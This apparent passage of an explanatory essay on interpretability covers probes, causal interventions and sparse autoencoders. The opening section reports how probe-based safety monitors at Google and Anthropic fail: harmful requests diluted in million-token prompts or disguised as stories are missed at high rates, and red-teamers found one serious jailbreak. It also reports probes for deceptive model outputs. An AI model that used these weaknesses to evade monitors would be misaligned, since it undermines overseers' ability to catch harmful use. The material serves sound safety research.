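| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.40% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 35.50% |
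| Rolling-window probe, trained on short prompts | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The long prompts could run to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them harmless computer code. A linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt misses a short harmful request because the harmless text dilutes the score. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations, but it had the same problem until the researchers trained it on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources. The rolling-window probe instead averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't cancel a high score. But taking a maximum risks false alarms, since a long prompt offers many chances for one. One probe that kept the single highest-scoring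 token for each of its 20 components missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts.

All these probes read the same layer, so the large differences on long attacks come from how they combined the activations and what data they trained on. Results were much worse on attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. The rolling-window probe missed over 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but the error rates in the table come from test sets, not from live use.

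Anthropic's system is designed to work even if its probe is often wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. A linear probe checks every exchange as the model writes. During training, the probe's score is averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't count as harmful content. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier that uses more compute also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

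In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. So the full system allowed more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated. That would be far too many false alarms if the probe refused requests by itself, but here a false alarm only uses some computing time. The probe also helped with the final decision, because its errors overlapped less with the separate classifier's errors than two such classifiers' errors did with each other.

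The 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, so it doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through. The evidence on that comes from people paid to attack the system, who found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours. This is evidence for the whole system rather than the probe alone, and it provides little evidence about attacks that use methods the testers didn't try.

### What a failed probe shows

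When a probe scores at chance, the network may lack the feature, but there are several other explanations. One is that the network encodes the feature in a form the probe can't read. The logistic probe on layer two scored 50% even though the layer contains complete information about *a*. A researcher can check for this by trying more flexible probes, with the controls described above.

A probe may also score poorly because it was applied to the wrong part of the model. Someone who tested only Llama's early layers for the truth of sums would get a poor score and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones. An AUROC near 0, however, means that the information is present but the probe ranks true and false statements backwards. Reversing the early truth probe's answers would make it almost perfect on negated statements.

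A shortage of examples can have the same effect, especially for rare behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. Using all the negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for the best probes. A weak result from a few examples therefore partly reflects the training set.

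Differences in probe results between models are harder to interpret. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes for deceptive arguments scored at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on versions trained to reason. The small models may not represent the difference between deceptive and non-deceptive arguments, may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or may produce deceptive arguments too clumsy to count as good examples. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) raises the possibility that a truth probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

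Factually correct labels can still make a good probe look inaccurate. Suppose a model is mistaken about a fifth of the statements in a dataset. A probe that perfectly detects what the model represents as true will agree with the labels only 80% of the time, and the 20% disagreement will look like a weakness in the probe or the representation. Tyagi and Heimersheim try to avoid this by keeping only cases that the model gets right. For honesty, they used a benchmark in which the model first answers a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and is then pressured to give a different answer. They dropped any question that the model initially answered wrongly, since a later false answer might be an honest mistake. Their spam filter was looser and kept some emails that the model was very unsure about.

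The evidence that a feature is absent is stronger if flexible probes, given plenty of well-labelled examples, fail to read it at every layer but succeed on a comparable feature. Even then, the network could hold the feature in a form that none of the probes can decode. This hardly matters to a developer building a monitor, because the monitor couldn't use a feature that no practical probe can read. It matters much more to a hospital that wants to be sure its network has discarded a patient's ethnicity, because later layers may be able to compute something that the probes could not.

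## Whether the network uses the feature: interventions

Suppose a probe can read patients' ethnicity from the activations of a hospital's network. The hospital will want to know whether the diagnoses depend on ethnicity, which the probe can't show. Layer one of the two-property example stores (3*b*, *a*). A probe reads *a* from this layer without error, but reversing *a* never changes the output. If *a* stood for ethnicity, the network would encode it perfectly, but it would not affect any diagnosis.

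To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to perform an intervention, in which they change the representation and observe what happens to the output.

### Readable features that a task doesn't need

Real networks also hold readable features that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help such a network, because it is the same in every example. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on equally many pairs of all sorts, and then probed both for tense. They did the same for whether the subject or the object of a sentence was singular or plural. These are the results for one design, where guessing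 would score 50%:

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random ones instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, so the kind of training still made almost no difference.

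This control has two weaknesses. When a property never varies, training doesn't push the network to use it, but doesn't push the network to suppress it either. The automatic sorting by tense also matched the probe's labels only 89% of the time, so the control probably included some present-tense sentences.

A second experiment avoids both problems. Networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe could still detect that letter with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, which did the main task equally well, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep irrelevant features.

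### Removing a feature to see what breaks

If a network uses a feature, removing the feature should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text around them. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the feature from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on.
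3. Repeat until no new linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from what is left, and measure its accuracy.

Any damage to the activations could hurt accuracy, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the text. Before any removal, accuracy was 94%.

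| Feature | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the feature | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
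| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are easy to read from this layer, but removing them did no harm. Across the six features, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, although six is a very small sample.

"Unused" here applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, accuracy fell a little. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and keep them in later ones without using them.

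The large drops at the top of the table are harder to interpret. Removing grammatical relations took 738 directions out of a 768-dimensional layer, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. A second control gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for basic part of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing them had also destroyed other information.

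### Erasing as little as possible

A more careful method comes from *LEACE* (2023), whose title is short for "least-squares concept erasure". It rests on a theorem: linear classifiers can do no better than ignore the activations exactly when every class has the same average activations. ("Better" means a lower loss, for a broad family of losses that includes the usual one for training classifiers.)

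In layer one of the two-property example, the average is (0, +1) when *a* is +1 and (0, −1) when *a* is −1. The method replaces (3*b*, *a*) with (3*b*, 0), which makes both averages (0, 0) and leaves *b* alone. In general, it computes

cleaned *x* = *x* − W⁺PW(*x* − μ)

where μ is the average of all the activations. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *LEACE* proves that no other edit of this kind (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant) achieves the same guarantee with a smaller average squared change.

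Even the smallest change that removes a feature can also remove information the network needs. Layer two stores the single number 3*b* + *a*, which averages +1 when *a* is +1 and −1 when *a* is −1. The only way to make the averages equal is to multiply the number by zero, which also destroys *b*. The output then fails, which could wrongly suggest that the network used *a*. The random control would expose this mistake, because removing a random direction from a one-dimensional layer does the same damage.

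The method can also leave much of the information about a feature in place. Take the product *a* × *b* in layer one. It is +1 for the activations (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and −1 for (3, −1) and (−3, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), so the method removes nothing, but a classifier that multiplies the two numbers recovers the product every time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erased representations with non-linear classifiers. It warns that even a linear score can remain informative when the averages are equal. If one class scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other scores 0, 0 and 0, both average zero, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly.

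Later layers are non-linear, so they can recover a feature from what remains after erasure. When Elazar and colleagues removed basic part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, later layers largely rebuilt it. Probes on those later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. For this reason, *LEACE* also proposes erasing a feature from every layer in turn.

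In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment with both methods. Accuracy before removal was again 94%.

| Feature | Original method | Its random control | LEACE | Its random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
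| Basic part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the feature in two of the three cases, so those large drops are not evidence that BERT uses the features. With LEACE, removing the feature did more damage than removing random directions in all three. BERT seems to use all three features, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Removing basic part of speech lowered accuracy by about 4 points with LEACE, compared with 32 with the original method.

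LEACE also did damage where one would expect. Removing basic part of speech cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", by 68 points and hardly affected accuracy on nouns and verbs. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries, but the original result for those is less doubtful because it showed no drop in accuracy, which removing too much information could not explain.

### Swapping a feature and predicting the result

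Erasing a feature can show that a network depends on it, but not how the network uses it. A stricter test uses a hypothesis about the computation to predict what the output should be after a particular change.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the theory behind such tests. The hypothesis takes the form of a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions in the two always correspond:

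translation of (the network's state after a change) = the simple model's state after the translated change

For an example, suppose that the developer now wants the output *a* × *b*. The simple model has variables A and B and the rule Y = A × B. The network still stores (3*b*, *a*) in layer one, and then computes

output = |⅓ × first number + second number| − 1

where the bars mean "ignore the sign". An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, tests whether the second number plays the role of A:

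1. Run the network on a base input with *a* = +1 and *b* = +1. Layer one is (3, 1) and the output is |1 + 1| − 1 = +1.
2. Run it on a source input with *a* = −1 and *b* = −1. Layer one is (−3, −1).
3. Run the base input again, but replace the second number in layer one with the one from the source. Layer one is now (3, −1).
4. Compute the output, which is |1 − 1| − 1 = −1.
5. Make the same change in the simple model by setting A to −1 and leaving B at +1. Then Y = −1, which matches.

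There are 16 such swaps, from four possible bases and four possible sources. The network's output matches the simple model's in all 16, so the interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps where the two outputs match) is 100%.

Another network stores (3*b*, *a*, *ab*) in layer one, and its output copies the third number. It also gives the right answer for every input, and a probe reads *a* perfectly. But swapping the second number has no effect on its output, so the result agrees with the simple model only when the base and the source have the same *a*, which is 8 times out of 16. The swaps therefore distinguish two networks that give the same answers and the same probe results for *a*.

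### Finding what to swap with a learned rotation

Trained networks rarely keep one feature per unit. Suppose a layer stores features *a* and *b* as (3*b* + *a*, 3*b* − *a*). For *a* = *b* = +1 this is (4, 2), and for *a* = −1 and *b* = +1 it is (2, 4). Copying the second number of (2, 4) into (4, 2) gives (4, 4), which no real input produces. Changing coordinates first avoids this problem. Half the sum of the two numbers is 3*b*, and half the difference is *a*. For (4, 2) these are 3 and 1. Replacing the 1 with −1 and changing back gives (3 − 1, 3 + 1) = (2, 4), which is what the layer stores for *a* = −1 and *b* = +1.

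This change of coordinates rotates the axes by 45 degrees, apart from scale and sign. In a real network, the right rotation is unknown. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to learn it, distributed alignment search. The researcher decides how many of the new coordinates should stand for each variable and starts with an arbitrary rotation. An algorithm then rotates the activations of a base and a source, replaces the base's chosen coordinates with the source's, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. If the output differs from the simple model's prediction, the algorithm adjusts the rotation but leaves the network unchanged. Finally, the researcher measures the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

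A task from psychology shows why the rotation matters. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to distinguish cases where both pairs match or both differ from cases where only one pair matches. The natural hypothesis is that it first judges each pair and then compares the two judgments. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work could not match this hypothesis to any groups of units in a trained network, but they found a match after applying a rotation.

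### Swaps that open an unused pathway

A learned rotation can still give a false positive. Suppose layer one stores (3*b*, *a*, 0), where the third number is zero for every real input, and the output is the sign of

first number + 10 × third number

In normal operation the output is always *b*, whatever the value of *a*. But an algorithm that looks for a swap that changes the output may find a direction halfway between the second axis and the third. Take a base with activations (3, 1, 0) and a source with *a* = −1. Swapping along this direction lowers the second and third numbers by 1 each, which gives (3, 0, −1). The sum is now 3 − 10 = −7, and the output flips. The swap read *a* from a number that the network ignores and wrote it into a pathway that is normally inactive, so the flip wrongly suggests that the network uses *a*.

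One check is to swap the two parts separately. Here neither swap has an effect, although swapping their mixture does. The output doesn't depend on the second number, and swapping the third replaces zero with zero.

Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 under the name "interpretability illusion". Sutter and colleagues cite counterarguments by Wu and colleagues and by Jørgensen and colleagues, and how much the problem undermines real results is still in dispute. A swap is suspicious when its effect depends on a component that doesn't normally vary with the feature. An unfamiliar internal state alone doesn't discredit a swap. If *a* and *b* agreed in all the data, the state (3, −1) from the earlier example would never occur naturally, but producing it would still be the right way to find out whether the network multiplies the two numbers.

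### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't say that the change of coordinates has to be a rotation. Any invertible mapping would do, including a very complicated one. Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the test worthless, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable. This is true of text, and of images whose pixels have a limited number of values.
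2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every possible output is reachable from every layer, by some choice of activations there.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
5. The network gives the same outputs as the algorithm on all ordinary inputs.

Some invertible mapping therefore makes the algorithm match the network perfectly under every interchange intervention. Many algorithms can solve the same task, and the network matches each of them under some such mapping.

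Assumption 2 is the most questionable, because any layer that merges inputs violates it, as layer three does in the two-property example. But Sutter and colleagues show that it almost certainly holds for transformers before training, if we ignore rounding. Assumption 3 can also fail, although in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every word in their vocabulary.

The network that stores (3*b*, *a*, *ab*) and copies the third number shows how a mapping can cheat. It failed half of the 16 swaps because it doesn't compute its output from the second number. Now change coordinates with

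(*x*, *y*, *z*) → (*x*, *y*, *z* − *xy*/3)

For real inputs the new third number is *ab* − *ab* = 0, so the base (3, 1, 1) becomes (3, 1, 0). Swapping in −1 gives (3, −1, 0), and undoing the mapping gives (3, −1, −1), because the third number is now 0 + 3 × (−1)/3. The output is −1, as the simple model predicts. All 16 swaps now succeed, but only because the mapping does the multiplication. A rotation couldn't do this, because it can only add scaled numbers from the base and the source, and the right answer requires multiplying the *b* of one by the *a* of the other.

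The experiments suggest that this problem arises in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, flexible non-linear mappings matched the natural hypothesis almost perfectly in every layer of a small network, and the match was over 80% even in a network with random weights. Rotations matched it well in the small network's early layers but much less well in the third, which a researcher could easily mistake for a discovery about where the network makes its judgments.

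Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesis had one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear mappings matched the hypothesis perfectly to untrained models of every size, although these models could not do the task at all. The theorem does not cover these results, because an untrained network violates assumption 5. With rotations, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and otherwise roughly followed how well the model did the task.

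Using only rotations assumes that the network stores the feature linearly, which is false for some features. But a researcher who drops that assumption has no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be, and a flexible mapping, like a flexible probe, can do the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues found that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task. At a minimum, researchers should run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If it succeeds there too, success on the trained network is very weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

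### Whether the match holds in new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and its most surprising consequence. They say that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some mapping matches to it, because the mapping lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that some of these matches explain nothing.

They argue that researchers need explanations that predict behaviour they haven't yet observed. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, they want to know how it will behave after more training, and the tasks they care about are open-ended. If they cared only about a fixed list of inputs and outputs, any perfect match would be as good as any other. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by judging each pair separately, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A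 hypothesis about a network should support similar predictions, and a contrived mapping probably won't, because it has so little to do with how the network processes new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear mappings and could then better predict how models would do on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency. Sutter and colleagues found that their non-linear mappings no longer gave a match when tested on sentences with names absent from the mappings' training data. They describe their theorem as a proof that a mapping exists, with no guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

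The reply explains convincingly what makes a match valuable, but it leaves a lot to the researcher's judgment. The mappings that failed on new names had passed the standard test on new sentences, so passing some test of generalisation is not enough. Nobody has a general rule for how different the new cases must be. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on mappings to vary with the system and the task. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on what the researcher wants to predict or control.

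If swapping the ethnicity direction leaves diagnoses unchanged on the scans used to find that direction, the hospital should repeat the swaps on scans from other machines and patient groups. It should also swap a feature that the diagnosis is known to depend on, because if the method can't detect that dependence, it wouldn't detect one on ethnicity either.

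## Whether a representation can be fully broken into features

Probes and interventions both begin with a feature someone has already thought of. A hospital might know to test its network for ethnicity, but if the diagnoses also depend on which scanner took the picture, the hospital won't find out until someone thinks to check. A complete list of the features in each layer would remove this guesswork.

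In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe a hope that a full list of a model's features would let developers verify, for instance, that the model will never lie. They point out that this hope seems to assume there is a single correct list.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It learns a dictionary of directions in activation space and rewrites each activation list *x* as a sum of a few of them. Nobody tells it which features to look for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form, which in words is

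strengths = σ(W_enc(*x* − *c*) + *d*)

reconstruction = W_dec · strengths + *c*

loss = |*x* − reconstruction|² + penalty on the strengths

The first line is the encoder, which computes how strongly each dictionary direction is present. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each dictionary direction (a column of W_dec) by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants *c* and *d* to lower the loss. The dictionary has many more directions than the layer has dimensions, so in principle it can separate features that the layer stores in superposition.

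Designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active directions small. The ReLU design uses the ReLU function for σ and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and needs no penalty. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and adds a penalty proportional to the number of nonzero strengths.

The directions come without names, and there are too many for people to label by hand, so Engels and colleagues used a common automatic method. A language model reads passages that activate a direction and writes an explanation of what they share. It then predicts, from the explanation alone, whether the direction will be active on other passages. Paulo and Belrose scored explanations in a similar way, with 100 active and 100 inactive passages per direction, and the average score was 0.72 out of 1. An explanation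 that described one direction as responding to percent signs scored 0.95.

### What 90% of the variance can leave out

Layer one of the two-property example stores (3*b*, *a*). Strengths can't be negative in the designs above, so a property that takes the values +1 and −1 needs two opposite directions. Here are three dictionaries for this layer.

| Dictionary directions | Active per input | Variance explained | What happens to *a* |
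|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 | 90% | Lost |
| One for each of (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) | 1 | 100% | Kept, but has no direction of its own |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 | 100% | Has its own pair of directions |

The first dictionary reconstructs every input as (3*b*, 0), leaving an error of (0, *a*). No other dictionary with two directions, one active at a time, has a smaller error. Training could therefore minimize the error and still lose *a* entirely.

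How much this matters depends on the later layers. If the network outputs *b*, replacing the activations with the reconstruction doesn't change the output. But the network that multiplied the two properties computed |⅓ × first number + second number| − 1. Given the reconstruction (3*b*, 0), it outputs |*b*| − 1, which is zero for every input.

The other two dictionaries both reconstruct the layer perfectly, so they differ only in their penalty. With directions of length 1, the third needs strengths of 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The second needs a single strength of √10, about 3.16. Training with the ReLU design would therefore favour the second dictionary, which lists four kinds of input instead of two properties. Someone could work out that two of its four directions go with *a* = +1, but only if they were already looking for *a*.

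### The error in real dictionaries

Researchers often test a dictionary by putting its reconstructions in place of the activations and running the rest of the model. They compare the resulting loss with the model's normal loss and with its loss when they replace the activations with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, its loss with a whole layer replaced by zeros is 10, and its loss with that layer replaced by reconstructions is 2.4. The dictionary recovers 95% of the loss, but the increase of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct next word only about two thirds of its former probability. The percentage is high because replacing the layer with zeros is so destructive. The score is also an average over ordinary text, so it would barely change if the reconstructions left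 out a feature that matters only in rare cases.

Engels and colleagues recount a dispute about how harmful these errors are. In 2024, Gurnee found that they raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. In later work, the difference disappeared when the comparison used changes pointing from one real activation towards another. Random noise is probably too mild a comparison, because most of it may have little effect on the model's output.

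The errors can also be partly predicted from the original activations. Engels and colleagues studied public dictionaries for three language models, two from the Gemma 2 family and one from Llama 3.1. A linear rule applied to the activations could usually predict 70–95% of the variance in the size of the error. It could also predict 15–72% of the variance in the error itself, depending on the dictionary. Directions missing from the dictionary would have this effect. In the two-property example, the first dictionary's error is the second number of the activations, so a linear rule predicts it exactly.

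Larger dictionaries had less of the linearly predictable error. But in the middle layers, the error that wasn't linearly predictable hardly changed as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, with the number of active directions held about constant. This suggests that missing directions aren't the whole problem, since larger dictionaries should eventually supply them. A better method of choosing the strengths cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5%, but it also left the error that wasn't linearly predictable nearly unchanged.

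Engels and colleagues suspect that the error that can't be predicted linearly is mostly not made of features a larger dictionary would find. To test this, they trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The one trained on the linearly predictable part left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the other left about 59%. The second dictionary's directions were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences fit their suspicion, but they are small and come from one dictionary for one layer. The stronger evidence is that the error that can't be predicted linearly did not shrink as dictionaries grew, although this trend has been observed only over the sizes people have tried.

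The model uses what is in the error. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. Small and large dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same words poorly, so the errors are concentrated in particular passages. A developer who cares about those passages can't rely on the average error over all text.

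### Directions that miss some of their cases

A direction with a convincing label may still fail to activate on some cases that the label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letter of a word, a feature whose correct labels nobody can dispute.

Some dictionaries split a feature between directions. In one dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one direction responded to words that begin with a small "l" and another to words that begin with a capital "L". This is easy to deal with, because anyone who wants all the words that begin with either can use both directions.

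A second problem, called feature absorption, is much harder to notice. Another dictionary for the same model had a direction that seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was not active on the word "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations classified it correctly. A direction for the word "short" itself was active instead. It pointed only slightly towards the probe's direction, but it was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of the feature as the dictionary's "starts with S" direction normally did.

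Two interventions confirmed that the "short" direction had taken over representing the first letter. Setting its strength to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name that letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the "short" direction that lay along the probe's direction, setting its strength to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The penalty on strengths explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular feature directions, each of length 1. A dictionary with one direction for each feature needs two strengths of 1 to represent the word "short", so the sum is 2. If the dictionary replaces the "short" direction with one halfway between the two, it needs only a single strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the combined direction gives a lower loss. Other words that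 start with "S" still activate the ordinary "starts with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, absorption appeared. Many important features have this structure. Every fracture is an injury, for example, so a dictionary for a hospital's network could have an "injury" direction that does not activate on fractures because fractures have their own direction. A radiologist who looked at the scans that activated the "injury" direction would see only injuries and have no reason to suspect that fractures were missing.

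Every dictionary in the study, including hundreds of public ones, showed some absorption. It was more common in larger dictionaries and those with fewer active directions. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 500 million activation lists and found that those trained on less data often had less absorption.

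Absorption is also one reason dictionary directions make poor detectors. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues chose the dictionary direction most similar to a linear probe and compared the two as classifiers. None of the public dictionaries matched the probes. Dictionaries with few active directions missed many words, while those with many gave more false positives. The probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which the dictionaries lacked. But a developer who wants to detect a known feature usually needs labelled examples anyway, if only to find the right direction, and might as well train a probe on them.

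### Different runs, different lists

If a layer had one correct list of features, two dictionaries trained in the same way should find roughly the same directions. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired each direction in one dictionary with a direction in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights led to the same pairing and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions).

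Two dictionaries of about 32,000 directions for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their directions. Dictionaries of 131,000 directions for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

Design also mattered, as ReLU dictionaries agreed more across runs than these TopK dictionaries. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that different runs shared over 90% of their directions. Some sparse autoencoders therefore give repeatable results, though the dictionaries with the best agreement were also small.

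Explanations of the unshared directions scored lower on average than those of the shared ones, but many scored well. One unshared direction responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The most similar direction in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Someone who had trained only that second dictionary would probably not have learned that the model tracks these abbreviations.

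Training more dictionaries finds more directions, but each new dictionary adds fewer. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the directions in each still had no match in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted this share levelled off above zero, which suggests each new run would keep adding directions that no earlier run had found.

Dictionaries also need much more data to learn the same directions than to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million activation lists. With 5 million, reconstruction was close to the reference. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the directions closely matched one in the reference dictionary, rising to 29% with 50 million. Given Paulo and Belrose's results, even two full-sized runs might fall well short of 100%. A dictionary can therefore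 pass the usual quality tests long before its individual directions are repeatable.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as the data grows, provided that several conditions hold, including that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it. More data doesn't guarantee either of these two conditions. Paulo and Belrose attribute differences between dictionaries to a failure of the second, because the loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve.

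Ghosh and colleagues summarise a more reassuring explanation from Gerasimov and colleagues. The directions that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and together they span much the same small regions of activation space each time. If this is right, the runs capture the same content in the layer and differ only in how they divide it up.

This eases the worry that dictionaries are finding patterns in noise, but it doesn't justify the list of features they produce. If the orientation of the axes is arbitrary, so is the choice of which directions get labels. A direction that contributes little to reconstruction may still matter to a developer.

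A direction that appears in every run still may not be a basic unit. Chanin and colleagues describe work by Bussmann and colleagues (2024), who trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a first. The second autoencoder split a direction for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". So whether "Einstein" counts as one feature or several depends on how finely someone chooses to divide it.

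### Scoring units for fidelity and stability

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines the conditions that the basic units of a representation would have to meet. These units, called "atoms", are directions that remain distinguishable from one another, and every activation list can be reproduced as a sum of a few of them. Two scores measure how close a set of directions comes to meeting both conditions.

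Fidelity is the share of the variance that the directions reproduce. Stability comes from a theorem about when a sum has only one possible breakdown. Suppose every activation list uses at most *K* directions and no two directions overlap by more than μ, where overlap is a kind of cosine similarity that takes the shape of the activation space into account. Then no activation list can be broken down in two different ways if

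μ < 1 / (2*K* − 1)

With 50 active directions, the limit is 1/99, so the directions have to be almost perpendicular. A few pairs in a large dictionary will nearly always exceed this limit. Stability is therefore defined as the largest share *q* for which the rule holds when *K* only has to cover a share *q* of the activation lists and μ only a share *q* of the pairs.

Individual neurons have high fidelity, since the layer's output is by construction a sum of their contributions, but low stability. Public dictionaries are usually more stable but reproduce the activations less well. Hu and colleagues propose a new design, BiJumpReLU, which allows negative strengths and sets a strength to zero if it lies between two learned thresholds. In the two-property example, a single direction could then serve for both values of *a*. These are their averages over six layers of Gemma-2-2B, on text from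 Wikipedia:

| Dictionary | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Public dictionary (Gemma Scope, smaller version) | 72.17% | 67.87% |
| ReLU | 75.46% | 85.58% |
| TopK, 50 active directions | 88.68% | 39.34% |
| TopK, 20 active directions | 79.61% | 84.86% |
| JumpReLU | 94.91% | 98.41% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.25% | 99.78% |

BiJumpReLU had the best average stability and fidelity in all eight combinations of model and data. The models included two image generators. Its stability was always above 98%, and its fidelity ranged from 85.5% to 97.25%.

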